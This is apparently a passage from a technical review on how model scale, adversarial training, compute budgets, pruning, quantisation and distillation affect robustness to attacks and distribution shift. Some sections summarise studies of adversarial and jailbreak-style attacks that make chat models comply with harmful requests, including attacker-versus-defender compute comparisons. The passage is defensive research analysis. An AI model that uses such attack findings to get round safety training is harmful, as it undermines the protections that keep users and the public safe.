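About 28% of the network's errors were on pictures with questionable labels, and the other 1,902 were genuine failures. No network, however large, can be expected to score 100% on a test that includes pictures with questionable labels.

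The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate assumes that people would get all 7,371 remaining pictures right, and it is based on three people who worked on the study. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so attacking another network would produce different altered pictures and probably a different number of invalid ones.

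### Size and adversarial training in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied similar questions with language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether film reviews were positive, and choosing the more helpful of two replies. They tested ten Pythia models, with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models all had the same pretraining data, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

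Attack success was the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

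Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. But these models had already had safety training, so the result does not show that size alone was enough.

Adversarial training made language classifiers of every size more resistant to attack. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, then trained the model on 1,000 examples that included altered and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, these classifiers usually kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

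Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer altered examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each example took more compute to process, and total compute was higher. Larger models that started out more robust remained more robust during training, but the gap did not widen.

The attacks a model faces in use can also differ from those in its training, which is itself a distribution shift. When the new attack differed only slightly in form, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it differed more, no model of any size resisted it reliably.

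### Compute for attackers and defenders

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute a defender uses for adversarial training with the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. On a log-log plot, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker's compute grew by a smaller proportion than the defender's.

Suppose, for example, that the slope is 0.5. If the defender uses four times as much training compute, the attacker then needs only twice as much compute to succeed as often. If both sides double their compute, attacks succeed more often. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

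The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. No model they tested had reached that point, and the forecast extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

The slope also leaves out some of the compute that each side uses. A defender does adversarial training once, while an attacker has to use more compute for each new input. But if the defender chooses a larger model, that model takes more compute every time it runs.

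### A reanalysis of the same training runs

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) used the public data from these runs to measure how the training compute needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, which made it harder to choose a method that gave a desired answer. The main analysis covered eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measured the compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy.

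defence compute ∝ N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78)

A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute to defend. The number of training examples needed scaled as N^−0.42, so a model ten times larger needed about 62% fewer. The two results are consistent, because the compute for each example grows roughly in proportion to N, so the total should grow as N^(1 − 0.42), or N^0.58.

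Every model in this family was pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. As a share of pretraining compute, defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, but it still took about 30 times more compute for the largest model. That increase would matter more than the falling share to someone choosing a model for spam detection, though not to someone who has already decided to build a large model.

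The estimated exponent was also below 1 on the other three tasks, at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, although the last estimate was too uncertain for Canale to classify. But smaller models were trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more gradually. This probably overstated what it took to defend the small models, which would make the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which were all trained with the same procedure, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the difference in procedure mattered.

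Some runs used a weaker attack in training, and none of the resulting models reduced the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target, whatever their size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. For these models, the kind of altered examples used in training mattered more than the number of parameters.

### How much size raises the cost of an attack

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute that attackers need to make chat models comply with harmful requests. It tested three Qwen2.5 models with the same kind of safety training. The table gives the average compute, in trillions of operations, at which attacks reached a 50% success rate, and the success rate after ten steps.

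| Parameters | Expensive attack: compute | Expensive attack: success (%) | Cheap attack: compute | Cheap attack: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99 | 8.2 | 99 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81 | 13.4 | 98 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73 | 22.8 | 94 |

The more compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but the less intensive attack needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the less intensive attack, so the 20-fold increase is a poor measure of how safe the larger model is in practice.

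Even that increase is partly due to the larger model's size rather than greater resistance. Each step of the compute-intensive attack runs the target model many times, and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step against it takes far more compute. The lower success rate after ten steps is better evidence that the larger model was harder to attack.

For the low-compute attack, the 2.8-fold increase may understate the effect of size, because the totals include the compute used by a separate model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and that compute does not depend on the size of the target. But the success rate barely changed either, so size gave little protection by either measure.

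Training affected the low-compute attack more than model size did. In a family of models that all had 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on example answers raised the computation needed for the attack from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion operations. Later training stages lowered it to 25.7 trillion in the final version, which was therefore less robust to the attack than the earlier fine-tuned version.

### Spending compute at inference

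A defender can also use more compute after training, by having the model reason for longer before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues found this helped against many text attacks but much less against altered images. With the most reasoning tested, attack success against one OpenAI model fell only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the altered input. They tested models that answer questions about pictures and that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The models labeled 200 pictures, in original and attacked versions, either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

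| Model | Adversarial training | Original, direct (%) | Original, with reasoning (%) | Altered, direct (%) | Altered, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

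The two largest models, with 90 billion and 72 billion parameters, lost most of their accuracy under attack, and reasoning did not significantly restore it. The model with heavy adversarial training lost no accuracy. The large models chose from 1,000 possible answers and the LLaVA models from 30, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the large models' losses under attack show that size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training.

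The table is weaker evidence that reasoning helps only models with adversarial training. On altered pictures, reasoning improved the LLaVA model without adversarial training by 6.5 points and the one with light adversarial training by 9.5 points, a difference of only six pictures out of 200. McDonald and colleagues count the smaller gain as not significant because they used a threshold of p < 0.01, but it would have passed the common threshold of 0.05.

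Another experiment shows the pattern more clearly. The researchers repeated an instruction that conflicted with the attacker's goal, instead of asking for reasoning, and counted the steps the attack needed. Repeating the instruction five times raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for the model with heavy adversarial training, but only from 6 to 7 for the model with none. The model with light adversarial training also gained little until the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes to the image, when its average rose from 19 steps to 27.

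They found a similar pattern in a 20-billion-parameter model built for long reasoning. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes pictures. The fine-tuning is done once, while the extra reasoning takes compute on every input. In the experiment with 200 pictures, the models could write up to 500 tokens when reasoning and 5 when answering directly, so producing an answer could take up to 100 times as much compute.

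## What robustness costs, and whether smaller networks can keep it

A developer who wants a more robust network can train a larger one, add training data, or collect labelled examples from the place where the network will run. A simple account puts these options on the same scale:

total cost = compute price × (6ND + 2NT) + cost of training data + cost of testing on shifted data

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and T the number of tokens the finished model processes in use. The cost of training data includes labelling. The formula assumes a single ordinary training run. Trying 20 full runs with different settings multiplies the 6ND term by 20, and adversarial training can multiply it by nine.

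Testing can cost more than expected because halving the margin of error takes four times as many labelled cases. If a model is right about 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error on its measured accuracy is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) for n test cases, or about 3 percentage points with 400 cases and 1.5 points with 1,600. At a hypothetical $5 per label, that improvement raises the cost from $2,000 to $8,000. Measuring worst-group accuracy can cost far more, because if the rare group makes up 1% of cases, a random sample needs about 40,000 cases to include 400 from that group.

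### Three ways to spend ten times the training compute

Training a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2×10²⁰ operations. With ten times that compute, a developer could train a model with ten times the parameters, ten times the data, or about 3.2 times as much of each. The table assumes 100 million uses of 1,000 tokens each and gives compute in units of 10²⁰ operations.

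| | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the data | 3.2 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 1 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 200 billion | 63 billion |
| Training compute | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Running compute | 20 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Total compute | 32 | 14 | 18.3 |

The three models take the same compute to train, but the largest takes more than twice as much as the smallest when training and running are added together. Running compute overtakes training compute once 2NT exceeds 6ND, which happens when the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. The 10-billion-parameter model reaches that point after 60 million uses and the 1-billion-parameter model after 600 million. With only 1 million uses, running adds less than 2% to the compute for any of them, so saving compute in use is a poor reason to choose the smaller model.

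The smallest model needs another 180 billion tokens of text, while the largest needs none. That much new text may be easy to collect from web pages but impossible from medical records. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinchilla study as arguing that parameters and tokens should grow equally to make the best use of training compute. That advice concerns ordinary loss and doesn't account for running costs or robustness.

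No study covered here compared these three options on the same shifted text, so any robustness figure for them would be a guess. The closest measurements come from Djolonga and colleagues' image experiments, where spending about ten times the compute on more images and longer training cut out-of-distribution (OOD) error by 20–30%, while a much larger network cut it by up to 5–20%. The best evidence on the balanced option comes from attacks on CIFAR-10, where a smaller network trained on more images beat a larger one at equal compute. The 36-model comparison did not isolate the effects of size and data, so its slopes can't provide the missing figures. In the materials experiments, more data of the wrong kind increased the error.

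### Who pays

The developer pretrains the model once, and the compute this takes can be divided among everyone who uses the model. If 1,000 organisations split the training compute in the example equally, each one's share is 1.2×10¹⁸ operations. Each organisation also runs the model 100,000 times, which takes 2×10¹⁸ operations with the largest model and 2×10¹⁷ with the smallest. An organisation using the largest model therefore needs more compute to run it than its share of the training compute.

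Many users can also share the cost of robustness fine-tuning like that of the pathology models. Test data are harder to share, because a hospital needs to know how the model performs on its own slides, which may differ from how it performs on another hospital's. Shifted validation data, which made larger training sets more useful in the table experiments, are harder to share for the same reason.

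For small models, these local costs can exceed the cost of the compute. If a processor performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the whole tenfold training run takes about 830 hours and costs $2,500, less than the $8,000 that one organisation would pay for 1,600 test labels. If all 1,000 organisations bought their own labels, they would spend $8 million. A model that took 10,000 times as much compute to train would cost $25 million at the same rate, more than all of those labels combined.

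### Falling prices

Compute, one of the costs of robustness, is getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

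If running costs fall 13-fold a year, a tenfold difference disappears in about 11 months. A buyer who can't afford a large model today might therefore do better to wait than to accept a less capable one. But waiting preserves robustness only if the cheaper model is as robust as the one it replaces, and a benchmark score doesn't establish this. For example, tumour detectors that did equally well at familiar hospitals varied widely at a new one. A cheap model may also match an expensive one on science questions because it was trained on more text like them, which would not help it with a different kind of question.

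Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different method, compiling about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusting them for quality using benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell much more slowly, by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, compared with 92% for Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall. One likely reason is that Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model at each level of performance.

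The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the price index by 0.49 log points a year. The estimated price of even ordinary performance therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. None of these estimates covers the price of labels, which doesn't fall just because processors improve.

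### Pruning

Compression might let a developer train a large network and then pay less to run it. One method, pruning, sets some of the weights to zero, usually those closest to zero, and trains the rest further to recover the lost accuracy. Most processors gain little speed from zeros scattered through a layer, so removing 90% of the weights does not make a network ten times faster. Removing whole neurons, or two weights in every block of four, saves more time.

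Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for damage from compression that doesn't show up in average accuracy. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each level of pruning, and tested versions that stored each weight with fewer bits. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than average accuracy had.

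| Version of ResNet-50 | Average accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Original (32-bit weights) | 76.68 | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.46 | 119 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.87 | 170 |
| 90% of the weights removed | 72.60 | 637 |

With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would look significant by chance, so the result for 16-bit weights means little. But chance cannot explain counts of 170 or 637 classes. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and fell on fewer classes.

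The networks with 90% of their weights removed usually disagreed with the originals on about 10% of the test images. These images were hard even for the original network, which classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly. People judged 20% of them to have a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. So pruning may remove some memorised labelling errors, which does no harm. But it also reduces accuracy on rare and unusual cases, which barely affects the average. If accuracy on a group that makes up 1% of the data falls by 30 points, average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points.

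Pruning lowered accuracy more on distorted pictures than on ordinary ones. Removing 90% of the network's weights caused a relative drop in accuracy of about 5% on ordinary pictures, 8% on pictures with altered brightness, and 40% on pictures with shot noise, a grainy distortion typical of low light.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) tested how many weights they could remove from a network before its accuracy dropped. They could often remove a large majority when the test images were familiar, but substantially fewer when the images were noisy or corrupted. They recommend not pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur, and pruning fully only if the developer can account for every shift during training. Few developers can do that, so the advice, taken literally, would rule out heavy pruning for most uses outside a laboratory.

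That advice may be too broad, because the harm depends on how the network is pruned. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six pruning methods on five networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the pruned networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. The two traditional methods, which prune during or after ordinary training, made the networks less robust, as in the earlier studies. The other four generally matched or improved the full network's robustness, with similar accuracy on clean pictures.

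Two of those four methods train the full network, remove some weights, rewind the training schedule to an early stage and train again. One of the two also resets the remaining weights to their early values. The other two methods start from a large network with random weights and use the training data to choose which weights to keep, without ever adjusting their values. These two methods gave the largest gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

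A network with 5% of its original weights can therefore be as robust to corruption as the full one. This is strong evidence that the finished network doesn't need to be large, but it isn't evidence that a developer could have started with a small one. The methods that used random weights worked better when the starting network was larger. Rewinding requires more training after each round of pruning, and reaching 5% takes 14 rounds if each removes 20% of the remaining weights.

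The gains also depend on the kind of shift. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) tested networks pruned in the same ways on both corrupted pictures and CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, in-distribution (ID) accuracy explained 85% of the variation in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for traditional pruning and 87% for the methods that keep random weights. With Gaussian noise, it explained only 16% and 47%, and for the random-weight methods, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Pruning can therefore produce unusual robustness to noise, but there is much less evidence that it does so for natural pictures.

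*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that, in control tasks, removing weights from a network can only improve a guaranteed limit on the damage from an attack, because it lowers a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The guarantee does not ensure good performance, since a controller that ignores its inputs has a Lipschitz constant of zero. In simulations of walking robots, robustness in one task rose until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which ordinary performance suffered. In another task, robustness collapsed when more than 50% were removed.

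### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. In practice, each small block of weights has its own scale, so a few large weights don't make the steps coarser for all the others. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter.

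Ayadi and colleagues tested Llama models quantised to between 2 and 8 bits. They also changed trivia questions in 15 ways that keep the meaning, such as adding typos, slang or emoji. The table shows the unquantised models' accuracy, averaged over the 15 changes.

| Parameters | Original questions (%) | Light changes (%) | Heavy changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33.8 | 19.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | 54.9 | 38.4 | 18.9 |
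| 8 billion | 69.1 | 51.9 | 28.3 |
| 70 billion | 72.8 | 70.6 | 50.3 |

The largest model beat the 8-billion-parameter model by only 3.7 points on the original questions, but by 22 points on the heavily changed ones. The larger model was clearly more robust than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, though the evidence comes from only four models and one dataset.

Quantising the 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits left its accuracy on changed questions close to that of the original. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits generally did better than a smaller one at 8 or 16. At 2 bits, and usually at 3, the damage from rounding outweighed the benefit of extra parameters. A 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes for its weights, compared with 140 at 16 bits, so quantisation makes some of the robustness of large models available with less memory. Pruning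 did not give comparable savings without losing accuracy.

Ayadi and colleagues also say that quantisation improves robustness, by which they mainly mean better uncertainty estimates rather than higher accuracy. They measured how often a model was more certain about a right answer than about a wrong one, and some 4-bit versions did better on this than the original. The unquantised 70-billion-parameter model gave more accurate answers than the 8-billion-parameter model, but its uncertainty did not help identify its wrong answers. It scored 50% on unchanged questions, no better than chance, compared with 72% for the smaller model.

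In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten CLIP-type image models and found that the effect on robustness depended on the type of shift. Among 8-bit versions that had lost less than 2% of their ordinary accuracy, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by a relative 8.9% on average, while accuracy on natural shifts, such as sketches and unusual photographs, generally fell slightly.

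Their explanation is that rounding hides small variations in a network's features more than large ones. Noise often affects the small variations, so hiding them makes the network more robust to noise. But rounding also removes fine details that the network may need to recognise an animal in a sketch or in an unfamiliar place.

Reliance on misleading cues also increased. To measure it, the researchers compared accuracy on animals in usual and unusual surroundings:

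relative gap = (accuracy in usual surroundings − accuracy in unusual ones) / accuracy in usual surroundings

With simple rounding, this gap, the share of accuracy lost in unusual surroundings, grew by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A model with 80% accuracy in usual surroundings and 60% in unusual ones has a gap of 25%. If the gap grew by 12.5 points and accuracy in usual surroundings stayed the same, accuracy in unusual ones would fall to 50%. Transforming the features before rounding them, then training the network further, avoided a significant increase at 8 and 6 bits, but the gap still grew by 4 points at 4 bits.

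Similar losses appear in models that control robots. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested four models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It compared each quantised model with its original on the same simulated tasks, first in standard conditions and then with changes such as a new camera angle, different lighting or reworded instructions. The table shows changes in success rate in percentage points. ActQuant and QuantVLA are methods designed for robot models, while AWQ is a general method.

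| Model and method | Bits per weight | Standard tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simple rounding | 4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| GR00T, QuantVLA | 4 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ | 4 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant | 4 | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| π0.5, simple rounding | 3 | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| π0.5, ActQuant | 3 | −2.5 | −5.3 |

Quantising to 8 bits by simple rounding caused no measurable loss on any of the four models. At 4 bits, general quantisation methods were safe on three of them, and specialised methods did worse. Most of the failures under shift had other causes; UniVLA's success rate fell by about 40 points even without quantisation.

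Bukhari and colleagues calculate that 200 attempts, the number behind one published claim of improvement, can reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points. Every loss in the table is smaller, so a test of that size could miss it. Their own tests used about 2,000 to 5,000 shifted tasks for each version, which is practical in simulation but would take a long time with a real robot.

Quantisation doesn't always make a model faster either. When a language model writes text, it spends much of its time loading weights from memory, so smaller weights speed it up. Ayadi and colleagues measured 9.9 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 16 bits and 3.8 at 4 bits. The robot model π0.5 processes its whole input in one pass. In that pass, arithmetic takes more time than loading the weights, and unpacking the smaller weights adds work. Quantising π0.5 to 4 bits cut peak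 memory by a factor of up to 2.3 on Nvidia's H100 processor, but no quantised version ran faster than the original. On the less powerful L4, some 4-bit versions were 4–7% faster.

### Distillation

Distillation, the method behind the small pathology models, gives the student more information than ordinary labels would. An ordinary label for a picture might be just "gull". A teacher network might give gull a probability of 0.70, tern 0.25 and pelican 0.05, which also tells the student that this bird looks more like a tern than a pelican. If q is the teacher's probability for each class and p the student's, training reduces

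loss = −Σ q × log p

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

The distillation loss compares the student with its teacher only on the distillation inputs. If those are all daytime pictures, the student can match its teacher perfectly on them and still behave differently on pictures taken at night. H0-mini kept the robustness index of its much larger teacher, so distillation doesn't always reduce robustness much. But its teacher and its distillation data both came from pathology, so this result is weak evidence about general-purpose language models.

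Distillation can reduce total compute if the model is used often enough. Suppose the developer in the earlier example trains the 10-billion-parameter model and distils it into one with 1 billion parameters, using 20 billion tokens. Each token requires 20 billion operations for the teacher's forward pass and 6 billion for the student's training step, so distillation takes 5.2×10²⁰ operations. In use, the student saves 18 billion operations per token, which offsets the compute spent on distillation after about 29 million uses. At 100 million uses, training, distillation and use together take about 1.9×10²¹ operations, compared with 3.2×10²¹ for training the large model and using it directly. But training a 1-billion-parameter model on ten times the data and using it as often takes only 1.4×10²¹, so distillation is worth the extra compute only if the student is more accurate or more robust than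 that model.
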